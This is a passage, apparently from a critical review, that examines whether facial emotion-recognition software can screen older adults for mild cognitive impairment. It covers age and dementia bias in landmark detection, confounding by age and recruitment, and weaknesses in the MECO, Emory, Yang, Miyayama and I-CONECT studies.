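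Faces probably do carry information about feelings, at least when a model can learn from a very large number of reactions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* describes an experiment with 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, which identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. However, none of the works discussed here set out to study cognitive impairment. Even if faces reliably show emotion in general, we would still not know whether the same signals persist in people with MCI.

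### Errors on older faces

Ageing causes the software to make errors even without disease. In *Age Bias in Emotion Detection*, Kim, Bryant and colleagues tested four commercial systems, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, on young, middle-aged and older adults. According to Gaya-Morey and colleagues, the systems did best on the youngest faces and worst on the oldest. They were wrong more often when they labelled an older face angry or neutral than when they gave a younger face the same label. The result for "neutral" matters most here, because that label separated Yang's patients from the healthy volunteers.

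FaceReader did better in a 2024 experiment that Gaya-Morey and colleagues also describe. Zhu and colleagues generated 80 artificial faces in four age groups and asked 496 people online to judge them. The program agreed well with them on the older faces (above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement) and poorly only on the children's. But each age group had just 20 images. Artificial faces also have no feelings to detect, so the experiment tested only whether the program agrees with onlookers.

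Pahl and colleagues tested two detectors of action units, including OpenFace, a free toolkit that several dementia researchers have used. OpenFace's macro F1 on five facial movements was about 0.37 at ages 15 to 34, 0.30 at ages 45 to 54 and 0.06 at ages 65 to 74. The last figure comes from a single person, and OpenFace's test data included only two people over 55. The other detector's score fell from 0.60 at ages 25 to 34 to 0.22 at ages 55 to 64, an age group with nine people. Many of the older faces came from one collection with poor image quality, which probably explains part of that drop. The downward trend is credible, but these numbers can't be used as the error rate for a 75-year-old.

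Glasses also interfere with the software. Pahl and colleagues found that OpenFace's score on the cheek raiser, one of the two movements in a happy face, dropped from 0.49 to 0.31 in people wearing glasses. Clinics can't ask patients to take their glasses off, because they need them to see the film.

A more basic problem is that the software may find expressions on faces at rest. In *Characteristic Facial Expressions During Visual Fixation in Japanese Older Adults*, Miyayama, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2026) filmed 50 people aged 65 or over while they looked at a cross on a screen for a minute and tried to keep their minds clear. They excluded five from the analysis because glasses or a fringe had kept OpenFace from locating the eyebrows accurately. In the remaining 45, OpenFace marked the corners of the mouth as pulled down in about 90% of frames and the inner eyebrows as raised in about 94%.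 Both movements are usually considered part of a sad expression.

OpenFace estimates movement in each frame from the face's appearance and shape, so it may have recorded some of the sagging and wrinkling of older faces as movement. That is more plausible than 45 people being sad for most of a minute spent looking at a cross. If a tool passes such measurements to an emotion model, older people may start with a sadness score that has little to do with mood.

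For most facial movements, OpenFace outputs both an intensity and a yes-or-no judgement of whether the movement is present. The two outputs come from models trained on separate data, and in this study they often conflicted. Of the measurements with an intensity above zero, 48% were also marked "not present". Two research teams could film the same patients and use the same toolkit but reach different conclusions because they chose different outputs.

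Developers can reduce the age problem with better data. In one experiment that Gaya-Morey and colleagues cite, training on the right age group improved accuracy by 22%. But suitable data is scarce. ElderReact, one of the few collections devoted to older people, contains videos of 46 people, all cognitively healthy.

### Errors on the faces of people with dementia

To measure a smile, most software first locates the mouth by placing a standard set of points, called landmarks, along the jaw, eyebrows, eyes, nose and lips. If a point on the lip is in the wrong place, the measurement will probably be wrong too.

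*Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Populations* (Taati, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) found that facial landmark detection was less accurate in older people with dementia than in those without. *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection* (Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) extended the comparison to seven detection methods, tested on 44 cognitively healthy older people and 42 long-term care residents with dementia. The researchers filmed each person lying on a bed, first at rest and then while a physiotherapist moved their limbs to find what hurt. They marked 68 landmarks by hand on eight frontal images per person and counted a detection as successful if its error was within 5% of the size of the face.

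All seven methods did 8 to 22 percentage points worse on people with dementia. The method that was most accurate on healthy faces succeeded on 92% of images of healthy people and 70% of images of people with dementia. The gap was larger around the mouth, eyes and nose than around the jaw and eyebrows. This is a problem for emotion recognition because smiles, grimaces and narrowed eyes occur around the mouth, eyes and nose.

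Retraining the methods on images from the same study, excluding the person being tested each time, gave mixed results. One method improved from 82% to 96% on healthy people and from 62% to 90% on people with dementia, narrowing the gap from about 20 points to 6. The gap grew for two of the other three retrained methods. Asgarian and colleagues conclude that retraining improves performance for both groups but does not remove the bias.

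The study's significance tests compared images, and each of the 86 people supplied eight, so the tests make the evidence look stronger than it is. People in long-term care may differ from healthy volunteers in frailty, dentures and how much the examination hurt, and any of these could make a face harder for the software to fit. The study did not include people with MCI, whose faces may be easier to fit. Still, a vendor who claims that a tool works equally well on people with and without cognitive impairment should have to provide evidence.

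### Whether a consistent difference is enough

Developers can reasonably reply that a screening tool does not need to identify emotions correctly. If people with MCI reliably get a different pattern of scores from people without it, the tool can use that pattern to separate the groups even if every emotion label is wrong.

The reply is sound within limits, but a developer who relies on it has to give up several other claims, most obviously the claim that the tool reads emotion. The tool measures facial movement and, to some extent, facial appearance, and its brochure should describe it that way.

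Miyayama and colleagues set a good example by comparing facial movements in people with low and normal MoCA scores without inferring emotions from them. OpenFace recorded no raising of the upper lip in 41% of frames from the low scorers and 14% of frames from the others, which they described as a candidate marker. The evidence is weak, since they tested 17 intensity measures and 18 yes-or-no measures without correcting for the number of tests. When they compared people rather than frames, the difference only just passed the 5% threshold (p = 0.045).

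A developer who doesn't claim that a tool's scores measure emotion can't use research on emotion to support the tool. For example, the developer can't cite a finding that people with mild cognitive impairment take less pleasure in a cheerful film to explain why the tool should work. The evidence has to come from directly comparing the tool's scores in impaired and unimpaired people who were recruited in the same way and resemble those the clinic will test.

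Since errors alone can separate people with and without cognitive impairment, improving the software could make screening less accurate. For example, if landmark detection fails more often in people with cognitive impairment, a version that tracked older faces better would remove some of the signal.

A vendor who argues that the emotion labels need not be correct for screening must also concede that staff cannot use them to decide that a resident is content or depressed. This is the most important concession, because a camera installed in a care home for screening will produce emotion scores all day, and staff will be tempted to use them as a mood chart.

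Errors are more dangerous when software is used to detect pain. The gap in landmark accuracy between people with and without dementia was largest around the eyes, nose and mouth, which software needs to track well to recognise pain. The review *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* treats Taati's results as a sign that biased algorithms are likely to be a problem in pain detection too. A resident with advanced dementia may be unable to say that her hip hurts, and a score of "neutral" could lead staff to withhold pain relief or miss a fracture. A tool needs separate validation in people with dementia before anyone uses it to detect their pain.

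### The MECO study

*MECO* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese dataset of older people's reactions to emotional films, provides the most direct test of these questions. It tests whether software can recognise what participants, including some with cognitive impairment, report feeling, and whether the same recordings can distinguish people with cognitive impairment from those without.

The team recruited 102 people and kept 42, after losing the rest to technical problems or incomplete participation. The 42 were aged 57 to 85, and 33 were women. The paper gives no breakdown of the other 60. If they were more impaired, more tired or less comfortable with the equipment than the 42, the results describe a group that is easier to assess than the people a clinic would see.

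Each participant watched six films in each of three sessions, held at least a day apart. The films lasted two to four minutes and were meant to provoke anger, boredom, happiness, sadness, tension or no particular emotion. A camera recorded the face, two electrodes on the forehead recorded brain activity (EEG), and another sensor recorded the heart's electrical signal (ECG). After each film, participants chose the emotion they had felt and rated its valence and arousal. The researchers merged boredom with neutral, leaving five categories, and cut the recordings into 30,592 four-second segments.

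For the reference standard, Chen and colleagues counted anyone who scored 26 or less on the MMSE as having MCI, without a clinical diagnosis. This gave 15 people with MCI and 27 healthy people. The MMSE misses most cases of MCI, so some of the 27 may have had it, and some of the 15 may have scored low only because they had little schooling. In their supplement, they state that they adjusted the cut-off for education, but the main paper gives a single cut-off for everyone, so it is not clear exactly how they formed the groups.

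#### Recognising the emotion or the viewing

Chen and colleagues tested emotion recognition in two ways. In one, they trained the software on the first 60% of every viewing, tuned it on the next 20% and tested it on the last 20%. In the other, a subject-independent test, they trained it on four-fifths of the participants and tested it on the remaining fifth. The table shows the average share of each emotion that the software recognised. Guessing would give 20%.

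| Signal | Later part of the same viewing | Unseen people |
|---|---|---|
| Facial action units | 48.0% | 25.9% |
| Head position | 52.5% | 22.7% |
| Image features from a neural network | 63.6% | 24.6% |
| EEG (best single measure) | 35.1% | 22.2% |
| Video and EEG together | 65.8% | 25.6% |

The best result was 65.8% on viewings the software had partly trained on, and 25.9% on people it had not seen. The gap is so large because segments of the same viewing are very similar. For example, when one woman watches a sad film of about 160 seconds, the recording is split into 40 segments. The software trains on the first 24 and is tested on the last eight. All 40 carry the same label because she reported her feelings once, at the end. Throughout the film she sits in the same chair and light, with her head at much the same angle and the electrodes in the same place.

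The software can therefore label a segment correctly by recognising which viewing it comes from. If it has learned to label this face, at this angle and in this light, as "sad", it will get the last eight segments right even if she has stopped feeling anything. Neighbouring stretches of video are nearly identical, so Miyayama and colleagues adjusted for this similarity when they analysed individual frames.

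The head-position result supports this explanation. Head position and angle predicted a person's emotion better than facial muscle movements did, but only when the software had been trained on part of the same viewing. For people who were not in the training data, head position was barely better than guessing.

Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results on unseen people to large differences in how individuals express emotion. They may be partly right, since software that has learned a person's habits could reasonably do better than software that has not. Their data would allow a fairer test, in which the software trains on a person's first two sessions and is tested on the third, recorded on another day with different films. They report only the two tests in the table, so it is unknown how much, if at all, the 65.8% would drop.

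For screening, the relevant figure is the one for unseen people, because a patient taking a first test has not already spent three sessions reporting her feelings to train the software. Even 25.9% may slightly overstate how well the software performs, because the unseen people watched the same films as the people in the training data, and a bright scene or a sudden noise can make everyone move at the same moment.

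#### Healthy participants and those with MCI

Chen and colleagues also found that the software, using video alone, recognised 65.5% of emotions in healthy people and 60.3% in people with MCI. They interpret the difference as support for the idea that people with MCI have less expressive faces.

The sample is too small to support that conclusion. Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, gives p = 0.22 on the individual results listed in the supplement. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 14 points in favour of the healthy group to 3 points in favour of the MCI group. A study would need about 85 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of the size observed.

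Individual results for people with MCI and healthy participants overlap almost completely. The best result among the 42 people (84.7%) came from someone with MCI, and the worst (34.8%) came from a healthy participant. With EEG added to the video, the gap between the two groups' averages falls to under 3 percentage points.

The software scored below 50% for five of the 15 people with MCI and one of the 27 healthy people. It may work normally for most people with MCI but badly for a minority, perhaps those with apathy. This is a hypothesis for a larger study, because the 50% cutoff was chosen after seeing the results. The scores also come from the test on familiar viewings, so a low score might only mean that the person shifted about in their chair.

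#### Screening for MCI

For screening, Chen and colleagues used only the stricter test, on people the models had not seen. The models classified people directly from the recordings as "healthy" or "MCI", without inferring an emotion first, so the study tested the developers' reply that a consistent difference is enough. The table compares two of the study's results with those of two strategies that use no recordings, calculated for the 27 healthy people and 15 with MCI.

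| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Heart signal (most accurate) | 63.7% | 41.8% |
| Video and EEG (best macro F1) | 59.2% | 54.6% |
| Calling everyone healthy | 64.3% | 39.1% |
| Tossing a coin | 50.0% | 49.0% |

The most accurate model was no more accurate than simply labelling everyone healthy. Its macro F1 was also close to that baseline's, which suggests that it labelled nearly everyone healthy. Chen and colleagues note that it was biased towards the larger group. The model combining video and EEG did identify some of the people with MCI, but its macro F1 was less than 6 points above that of a coin toss.

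The comparison is approximate because the models appear to have been scored on four-second segments, while the two simple strategies are scored on people. Each group's share of segments should be similar to its share of people, since everyone in the final dataset completed all three sessions. But a clinic would need one answer per patient, and the paper does not report how often a person's segments, taken together, gave the right answer.

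The models also predicted each person's MMSE score, with an average error of at least 3.2 points. The healthy group scored between 27 and 30, so an error of that size is enough to put most of them in the MCI range.

Chen and colleagues present these models as simple baselines for others to improve on. A better model or a larger sample may find a difference they missed.

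## Evidence from facial expression

Researchers look for cognitive impairment in the face in two ways. Some use software to label the face with scores for emotions such as happiness and sadness, and a classifier predicts impairment from those labels. Others give the classifier general facial features, so it can use anything in the picture, including wrinkles, head position, lighting and how long the person is on screen. Only studies with emotion labels can show that emotion itself helps to reveal impairment. In the largest study of faces, researchers tried both approaches on the same people, and neither predicted impairment as accurately as age alone.

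### The Emory study

Jiang and colleagues filmed 493 people at Emory University in Atlanta during a memory test on a tablet. Participants looked at 20 pictures for five seconds each, then at the same pictures with one object added or removed. They did not have to memorise or answer anything. The test's designers intended it for eye-tracking, because someone who remembers the first version tends to look longer at the part that changed. The tablet's camera also recorded the whole face, so Jiang's team could analyse the same videos for emotion.

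The reference standard was the MoCA. The 256 people who scored 24 or less counted as impaired and the other 237 as unimpaired. Many of the impaired were well past MCI. The impaired group's average score was 17.6, and clinicians had diagnosed dementia in 119 participants and MCI in only 80. Jiang and colleagues do not report how well facial expression distinguishes MCI from normal cognition, which is probably harder than distinguishing the mixed impaired group from the unimpaired group.

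The team labeled emotions using a neural network trained on AffectNet, a collection of about 400,000 faces from the web. For each frame, the network estimated the probability of each of seven categories (neutral, happiness, sadness, surprise, fear, disgust and anger), and the team averaged these probabilities over the recording. The network matched the human label on 63.3% of AffectNet's test images, slightly above the 60.7% agreement between two human annotators. On front-facing laboratory photographs, its accuracy was 90.1%. Nobody measured its accuracy on the Emory participants.

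Jiang's team doubted that emotion labels learned from presumably younger, healthier faces would fit these participants, so they also tried the network's internal face features. These are numbers describing the face that the network computes just before it assigns an emotion label.

People with low MoCA scores looked happy or neutral less often than the others, and sad or angry more often. The pattern held when the researchers excluded everyone with current depression. But they did not adjust this comparison for age, and the low scorers were older, with an average age of 73.3 years against 67.5 for the rest. Emotion software tends to detect signs of sadness in older faces at rest, so part of the difference may come from ageing skin.

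The table shows how well different kinds of information separated the two groups.

| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Emotion labels | 0.609 |
| Internal face features | 0.657 |
| Age | 0.669 |
| Age and face features | 0.677 |
| Education | 0.642 |
| Education and face features | 0.698 |
| Eye-tracking | 0.729 |
| Eye-tracking and face features | 0.766 |

In 1,000 pairs of one impaired and one unimpaired person, the emotion labels would correctly identify the impaired person in about 609, while comparing ages would do so in about 669. These are fair estimates, at least for this sample, because the team kept each person's recordings together when splitting the data and repeated the cross-validation 100 times.

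Among the 179 people whose sex the researchers knew, the classifier was also more accurate for men (72.4%) than for women (59.1%).

#### The claim of independence from age

According to the abstract, the classification was "largely independent of sex, race, age, education level, mood, and eye movements". For sex, race, education and depression, Jiang and colleagues argue that adding the face features to each variable gave a significantly better result than the variable alone, so the face must contain information that the variable does not.

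That argument fails for age, because adding the face features to age raised the AUC only from 0.669 to 0.677, and the F1 score fell slightly. The researchers acknowledge no improvement and suggest that ageing may contribute to both cognitive decline and changes in expression. They still call the classifier independent of age, because they plotted its accuracy at different ages and found no correlation.

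A classifier that is equally accurate at every age may still be relying on age. In a hypothetical example, 60% of people over 70 are impaired and 40% of people under 70 are. Software that guesses age from wrinkles and flags everyone who looks over 70 would be right about 60% of the time in both groups.

The same problem weakens the claims about the other variables. Adding the face features to education improved prediction, but a face shows roughly how old someone is, and age alone predicted impairment better than education did. Age could also explain the gain from adding the face features to eye-tracking, from 0.729 to 0.766, since the team did not test eye-tracking with age.

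These results don't prove that age is the only useful information in the face. The network produces many numbers, and with 493 people a classifier may miss a weak signal among them. But a vendor who cites this study as evidence for emotion recognition should be able to show what the emotion scores add to a prediction based on the patient's age, education and mood.

#### Volunteers and clinic patients

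The Emory Healthy Brain Study supplied 258 participants, and clinics affiliated with Emory's Alzheimer's research centre supplied the other 235. Nearly all the clinic patients had a diagnosis of dementia, MCI or a memory complaint, and 40 met the criteria for depression, compared with one person from the Healthy Brain Study.

Most of the low scorers probably came from the clinics, although at least 21 must have come from the Healthy Brain Study, because the clinics supplied only 235 people. A classifier could therefore do better than guessing by telling clinic patients from volunteers, without detecting anything about cognition. It might pick up differences in medication, mood or the recording itself. The team filmed in clinical testing rooms lit by windows and overhead lamps, and does not report whether the two groups used the same rooms.

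One result fits this explanation. The face features alone reached an AUC of 0.657 in the full sample, but combining them with race in the 342 participants whose race was known gave an AUC of 0.553. The smaller sample gave the classifier less to learn from, but it was still more than two-thirds of the original. If the participants with missing race data came mainly from one source, the remaining group would be less mixed, and a classifier that relied on differences between the sources would do worse. Jiang and colleagues do not report which sources those participants came from, so this is only a possibility. They could test it by training and evaluating the classifier on each source separately.

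The researchers ran only one classification within a single source, in which they tried to identify the type of impairment in 232 clinic patients. The five categories were Alzheimer's dementia, other dementia, MCI due to Alzheimer's, other MCI, and a memory complaint without impairment. Accuracy was 27.6% with the emotion labels, 25.7% with the face features and 27.5% with eye-tracking. The researchers point out that these results beat the 20% expected from random guessing, but they are below the 31.9% accuracy of labelling every patient with Alzheimer's dementia, which 74 of the 232 had.

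MoCA scores did better, at 48.1%, but only by separating milder from more severe impairment. They could not distinguish Alzheimer's disease from other causes either.

#### Stress from the earlier tests

Most people in the study took the MoCA, a cognitive test, just before they were filmed. Those who struggled with it might have looked unhappy as a result, and the classifier would then be detecting their reaction to the test.

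Jiang and colleagues checked whether taking the MoCA first had affected their results by using recordings from repeat visits, when participants had not taken it beforehand. The AUC was 0.526 on those visits and 0.540 on an equal number of first visits, which they took as evidence that the earlier testing did not matter. But each comparison used only 118 videos and both results are close to guessing, so the check could hardly have detected an effect. Their better argument is that stress should fade during a relaxing picture task, and they found no change in expression over the course of the task.

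### Reactions to films

Ordinary pictures give people little reason to show emotion, so other researchers use film clips that should make almost anyone smile or frown. An early example, *Deep Convolution Network Based Emotion Analysis for Automatic Detection* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2021), analysed how the emotions on the faces of 61 older people changed as they watched videos. The system identified cognitive impairment with 73.3% accuracy.

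That figure is hard to interpret. No whole number of people out of 61 gives exactly 73.3%, so it may be an average over several rounds of testing. Alsuhaibani, Dodge and Mahoor (2023), in *Detection of Mild Cognitive Impairment Using Facial Features in Video Conversations*, also report that Fei's team selected the periods in which the emotions of impaired and unimpaired people differed most. This is reasonable if the team used only the training group to choose the periods, but if they used everyone, the result is too optimistic.

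Yang and colleagues used a simpler measure than Fei's. They checked whether, and how soon, a person reacted to a film with a fitting expression. During the short cheerful clip, 65% of the healthy group, 20% of the MCI group and none of the dementia group did so.

The software first recorded each person's relaxed face for five seconds as a baseline. It then looked for the first period of at least two seconds in which the face differed from the baseline and appeared to show an emotion, so a smile shorter than two seconds counted as no reaction. The software also ignored frames in which it was less than 60% confident of the label. The people with MCI were on average almost eight years older than the healthy volunteers, so if the software is less confident about older faces, it will have recorded fewer reactions from the MCI group.

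Yang and colleagues found slower reactions in the impaired groups. After adjustment for age and education, the average time to a reaction during the 14-second clip was 9.0 seconds for healthy people, 13.9 for those with MCI and 14.7 for those with dementia. But the study assigned a time of 15 seconds to anyone who never reacted. Since 16 of the 20 people with MCI stayed neutral, their average mostly reflects missing reactions rather than speed.

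The table shows how well the reaction time separated the 20 people with MCI from the 20 healthy ones.

| Task | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful film, 14 seconds | 0.803 | 90% | 70% |
| Cheerful film, 52 seconds | 0.560 | 50% | 80% |
| Sad film, 48 seconds | 0.783 | 85% | 70% |
| MMSE memory and arithmetic questions | 0.741 | 75% | 80% |

These are the best figures for MCI from any study that relies on emotion labels alone, but nobody has tested them on new people. Yang and colleagues chose each cut-off, such as 11.48 seconds for the short cheerful film, because it gave the best combination of sensitivity and specificity in these same 40 people. They did not use cross-validation and describe the results as preliminary. Even if they had fixed the cut-off in advance, 18 out of 20 would be compatible with a true sensitivity from 70% to 97%, and 14 out of 20 with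 a true specificity from 48% to 85%.

Age is again a serious alternative explanation. If ages in both groups are roughly normally distributed, the age gap between the groups would give age alone an AUC of about 0.80, the same as the best film. The difference in reaction times remained after the researchers adjusted for age, so the films may well capture something besides age, but we can't tell how much from the unadjusted AUC.

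The reference standard also differed between groups. Neurologists assessed the people with MCI and rated their impairment using interviews and brain scans. The healthy volunteers only had to score at least 26 on the MMSE and report no diagnosis of dementia. Because the MMSE misses most cases of MCI, a few of the 20 volunteers may have been impaired.

The accuracy would probably be lower in a clinic, because Yang excluded people with Parkinson's disease or facial paralysis after a stroke and people taking some psychiatric drugs, whom a test that looks for missing reactions is most likely to flag wrongly. *AI-Based Facial Emotion Analysis for Early and Differential Diagnosis of Dementia* describes a study in which Chu and colleagues used both face and voice to distinguish MCI from dementia. Their accuracy was 76%, and it rose to 88% when they excluded people with depression and anxiety.

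Yang's participants also had to be between 50 and 75 years old. In the Hisayama surveys, about two-thirds of the people with MCI were 75 or over.

In the Chinese MECO study, models tested on the film reactions of people not in the training data detected MCI barely better than chance. This is a reason for caution, although the study used a different method and a less reliable reference standard. A larger study of Yang's films would be worth doing, with healthy and impaired people of the same age and a cut-off fixed beforehand.

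### Faces at rest

Miyayama and colleagues filmed older people in Tokyo looking at a cross, a task not meant to elicit emotion, and compared the movements that OpenFace detected in those with low and normal MoCA scores. Unlike a film or a conversation, this task has no story to follow and requires only enough language to understand a short instruction.

The study's two groups are also better matched than Jiang's or Yang's. The 31 people who scored 25 or less and the 14 who scored 26 or more came from the same three sources: previous research participants, a recruitment company, and an agency that finds work for older people. Their average ages were almost identical (74.3 and 73.9), and they did not differ significantly in education or depression scores. Age and recruitment are therefore unlikely to explain a difference between their faces.

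The reference standard is weaker. The low scorers averaged 23.7 on the MoCA and had no clinical diagnosis, so some probably have no lasting impairment. Miyayama and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the group as having lower screening performance, not MCI.

The only facial movement that differed was the upper lip raiser, which had an OpenFace reading of zero more often in the low scorers. With about 51 comparisons, one such difference could easily be due to chance.

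The frame-by-frame analysis gave a much lower p-value (p < 0.001) than the comparison of people (p = 0.045), but it also estimated that the odds of a zero reading were more than a thousand trillion times higher in the low scorers. No real difference in lip movement could be that large. Such an estimate usually means that the size of the effect could not be estimated reliably, so the comparison of people is safer to rely on.

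Miyayama and colleagues asked whether the low scorers moved their lips less or had differently shaped faces. They reasoned that a fixed feature, such as a deep fold beside the mouth, would already be visible at the start, so they compared the first frame analysed from each person. The groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.10), and the researchers concluded that movement may be the explanation. But with only 45 people, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence against differently shaped faces. The estimated odds of a zero reading in that frame were about seven times higher in the low scorers, which fits a difference in appearance just as well.

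The team did not examine participants' teeth, although missing teeth or loose dentures could affect the upper lip. It also did not calculate sensitivity, specificity or an AUC, because it aimed to find candidates for later research. Clinics cannot use the result yet, but other researchers could easily try to replicate it.

In earlier work, Umeda-Kameyama and colleagues used software to distinguish people with dementia from healthy people in ordinary portraits of resting faces. Miyayama and colleagues report that the software's score was more closely related to cognition than to age, and Alsuhaibani's paper reports that the software worked better on the lower half of the face. Umeda-Kameyama's team suspected that it relied on wrinkles and features around the mouth. If so, it was measuring how the face had aged, and emotion contributed little to the score.

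### Conversations on video

The Internet-Based Conversational Engagement Clinical Trial (I-CONECT) recorded many video calls, which most people would find more natural than staring at a cross. The trial tested whether regular conversation helps socially isolated people aged 75 or over, some with MCI and some without. Those in the main group had half-hour video chats with trained staff four times a week, each on a set theme. Neurologists and neuropsychologists agreed on each person's diagnosis, which is a much better reference standard than a single MoCA score.

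Alsuhaibani and colleagues used general facial features from these calls, without emotion labels. One neural network learned to compress each face image into 128 numbers. A second network took short sequences of these numbers and classified the person as having MCI or normal cognition. The researchers ran a separate experiment for each of four conversation themes and tested the second network on people it had not seen. They also tried giving it the position of each sequence within the call and within the person's turn to speak.

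| Theme | Videos used | Accuracy, face features only | Accuracy with position added | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summertime | 30 of 66 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 53.3% |
| Self-care | 30 of 60 | 70.0% | 66.7% | 53.3% |
| Halloween | 32 of 59 | 84.4% | 87.5% | 56.3% |
| Cities and towns | 39 of 59 | 76.9% | 79.5% | 51.3% |

All the results beat the majority baseline, but other papers tend to quote the best one, 87.5%, which is 28 of 32 people classified correctly. Adding position information to the Halloween videos improved the result by one person.

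The researchers also compared different sequence lengths, amounts of overlap and training formulas on the same small groups. Accuracy on the Halloween theme ranged from 75% to 87.5% across these settings. Reporting the best setting after seeing how each one performs makes a tool look more accurate than it will be on new patients.

Position information also gives a network cues other than facial expression. Alsuhaibani and colleagues plot an example in which the people with MCI spoke for shorter stretches, and they interpret this as interviewers having to follow up more often. A network given the length of each turn can use this pattern without any information from the face.

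The study's main practical weakness is that the researchers had to discard nearly half of the videos. They rated the videos by hand and kept only those with clear faces and acceptable lighting, which left 131 of 244 recordings across the four themes. Some participants did not show their faces for most of the call. A home screening tool would fail for many of the same people, and if people with MCI find it harder to position a camera, it would fail more often for the people it is meant to find.

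Mu, Bibars and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting cognitive impairment and psychological well-being among older adults*, used the same trial and reached a less favourable conclusion about facial measures. They analysed first-week calls from 39 people, 22 of whom had MCI. Their facial measures included seven emotion scores, action units and features from a general image network. They tested each model on people left out of its training data and averaged the results over 100 rounds of cross-validation. They tried many combinations of signals and classifiers and reported the best one for each task, so their top figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

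Mu and colleagues' best model for diagnosing MCI used voice, language and demographic information, and reached an AUC of 0.69. Adding facial expression and heart signals made it worse. They suggest that people with MCI differ so much from one another in expression that the model could not find a common pattern.

The face was more useful for predicting how people felt about their lives, which is a more natural use of emotion recognition. Combining facial, heart and demographic information gave the best results for satisfaction with social relationships (AUC 0.75) and psychological well-being (0.72), both measured by questionnaire. In *Comparing the Emotion Status of Individuals With MCI*, a separate analysis of 127 people in I-CONECT, Yu, Wild and colleagues (2021) found that those with MCI reported more sadness, fear and stress. Software that detects MCI from faces in this trial may therefore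 partly be detecting unhappiness, which has many other causes.

Facial expression may still be useful despite the conflicting results of Alsuhaibani and Mu. Alsuhaibani's network could use details that Mu's summaries may have lost, and both samples were small. But only Mu's team compared the face with speech in the same people, so Mu's result is the better estimate of what facial expression adds to a tool that already analyses speech.

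A Japanese study combined both approaches. According to *AI-Based Facial Emotion Analysis for Early and Differential Diagnosis of Dementia*, Okunishi and colleagues (2025) used action units, eight emotion categories, valence and arousal, and general face features. They reached 83.4% accuracy for MCI and 86.2% for dementia on a selected subset of the PROMPT dataset. Because the features were used together, the accuracy does not show whether emotion contributed anything. The selected subset may also be easier to classify than the patients who come to a clinic.

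### The main studies compared

| Study | What the software used | Task and people | Reference standard | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Emotion labels, or internal face features | Looking at pictures; 493 people | MoCA of 24 or less | AUC 0.609 for labels, 0.657 for features | Age alone did better; two different recruitment sources |
| Fei and colleagues | Emotion labels | Watching videos; 61 people | MoCA | 73.3% accuracy | Small sample; possible selection of favourable periods |
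| Yang and colleagues | Time to first emotional reaction | Films and MMSE questions; 20 healthy, 20 MCI, 20 dementia | Clinical assessment for patients, MMSE for healthy people | AUC 0.560 to 0.803 for MCI | No validation; healthy group much younger |
| Miyayama and colleagues | Facial movements, no emotion labels | Looking at a cross; 45 people | MoCA of 25 or less | One movement differed | No measure of accuracy; many comparisons |
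| Alsuhaibani and colleagues | General facial features | Video chats; 30 to 39 people per theme | Clinical diagnosis | 66.7% to 87.5% accuracy | Nearly half the videos discarded; settings compared on the same people |
| Mu and colleagues | Emotion labels and general features, with other signals | Video chats; 39 people | Clinical diagnosis | Face and heart signals lowered accuracy for MCI | Very small sample |

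### Tools under development

Several teams are still working on facial analysis, mostly by adding other signals or making the recording less intrusive. *Cross-Enhanced Multimodal Fusion of Eye-Tracking and Facial Features for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2025) uses the combination that worked best at Emory, with a new network designed to detect changes along the horizontal and vertical directions of the face. It targets Alzheimer's disease, so a clinic screening for MCI would need separate evidence. The Tokyo team has also recorded conversations, posed expressions, eye movements, brain activity and brain scans from the people who looked at the cross, and plans to report these separately.

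*Passive Dementia Screening via Facial Temporal Micro-Dynamics Analysis* (2025) proposes the screening method least dependent on a clinic. It would use short, unscripted videos of people talking to a camera, recorded without a clinician or researcher. The software would track tiny facial movements over time and ignore what the person says, so that it could work in any language. Training it would require a reliable diagnosis for each person filmed, which ordinary footage rarely includes. The software would also be more likely to mistake differences in camera, lighting and topic for impairment than if everyone were recorded on a fixed tablet in a testing room.

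Apathy may appear before memory problems. *Digital human could allow for better early dementia detection* (Texas A&M University, 2026) describes a virtual interviewer that asks patients about apathy while the system monitors their facial expression, response time and biological signals. Mark Benden, who leads the project, hopes to combine this information into a "Digital Apathy Signature" that shows how severe the apathy is and distinguishes it from similar conditions. The team has not published accuracy figures.

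Measuring apathy openly is more honest than presenting a flat face as evidence of poor memory, and a doctor could use the result to start a conversation about motivation and mood. But facial expression may add little to the measurement. In Zeghari's study of patients in Nice, overall facial movement explained only about 7% of the variation in emotional blunting, and only when patients were telling an unhappy story. Slow responses are not specific to apathy, since depression, Parkinson's disease and poor hearing can also cause them.

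Benden's team also needs a reference standard to check the new score against. The obvious choice is the existing apathy questionnaires, but Benden criticises them as subjective and prone to recall errors. If the score and the questionnaires disagree, the team will have to show which is right, for example by following patients for several years to see which better predicts dementia.

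## Evidence from speech, EEG and combined signals

Mu and colleagues detected MCI less well when they added facial measures to voice and language, so speech looks like the better signal. But most of what we can learn about cognition from speech comes from word choice and pauses. Hardly anyone has tested whether emotional tone adds to that, and the evidence from emotional EEG is even weaker.

### Words, delivery and emotional tone

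Many speech studies ask participants to describe the Cookie Theft picture, a drawing of a woman washing dishes while the sink overflows and children steal cookies, one of them on a tipping stool. A recording of the description contains three kinds of information.

| Information | What software measures | Typical change in Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Words and grammar | Vocabulary, repetition, sentence structure | Fewer different words, simpler sentences |
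| Delivery | Pauses, speaking rate, "um" and "ah", steadiness of the voice | More pauses |
| Emotional tone | Pitch, loudness and tempo, converted into joy, sadness and so on | Unclear |

The changes in words and pauses are well established. Jeong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *DementiaBank-Emotion*, call the emotional side of Alzheimer's speech underexplored.

Delivery and emotional tone are hard to separate because software measures both from pitch, loudness and timing. Jeong's team gave its human raters a list of cues for each emotion. The cues for both sadness and disgust were low pitch, little variation in pitch, low volume and a slow pace. A person searching for a word may also sound this way.

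### From a voice to an emotion score

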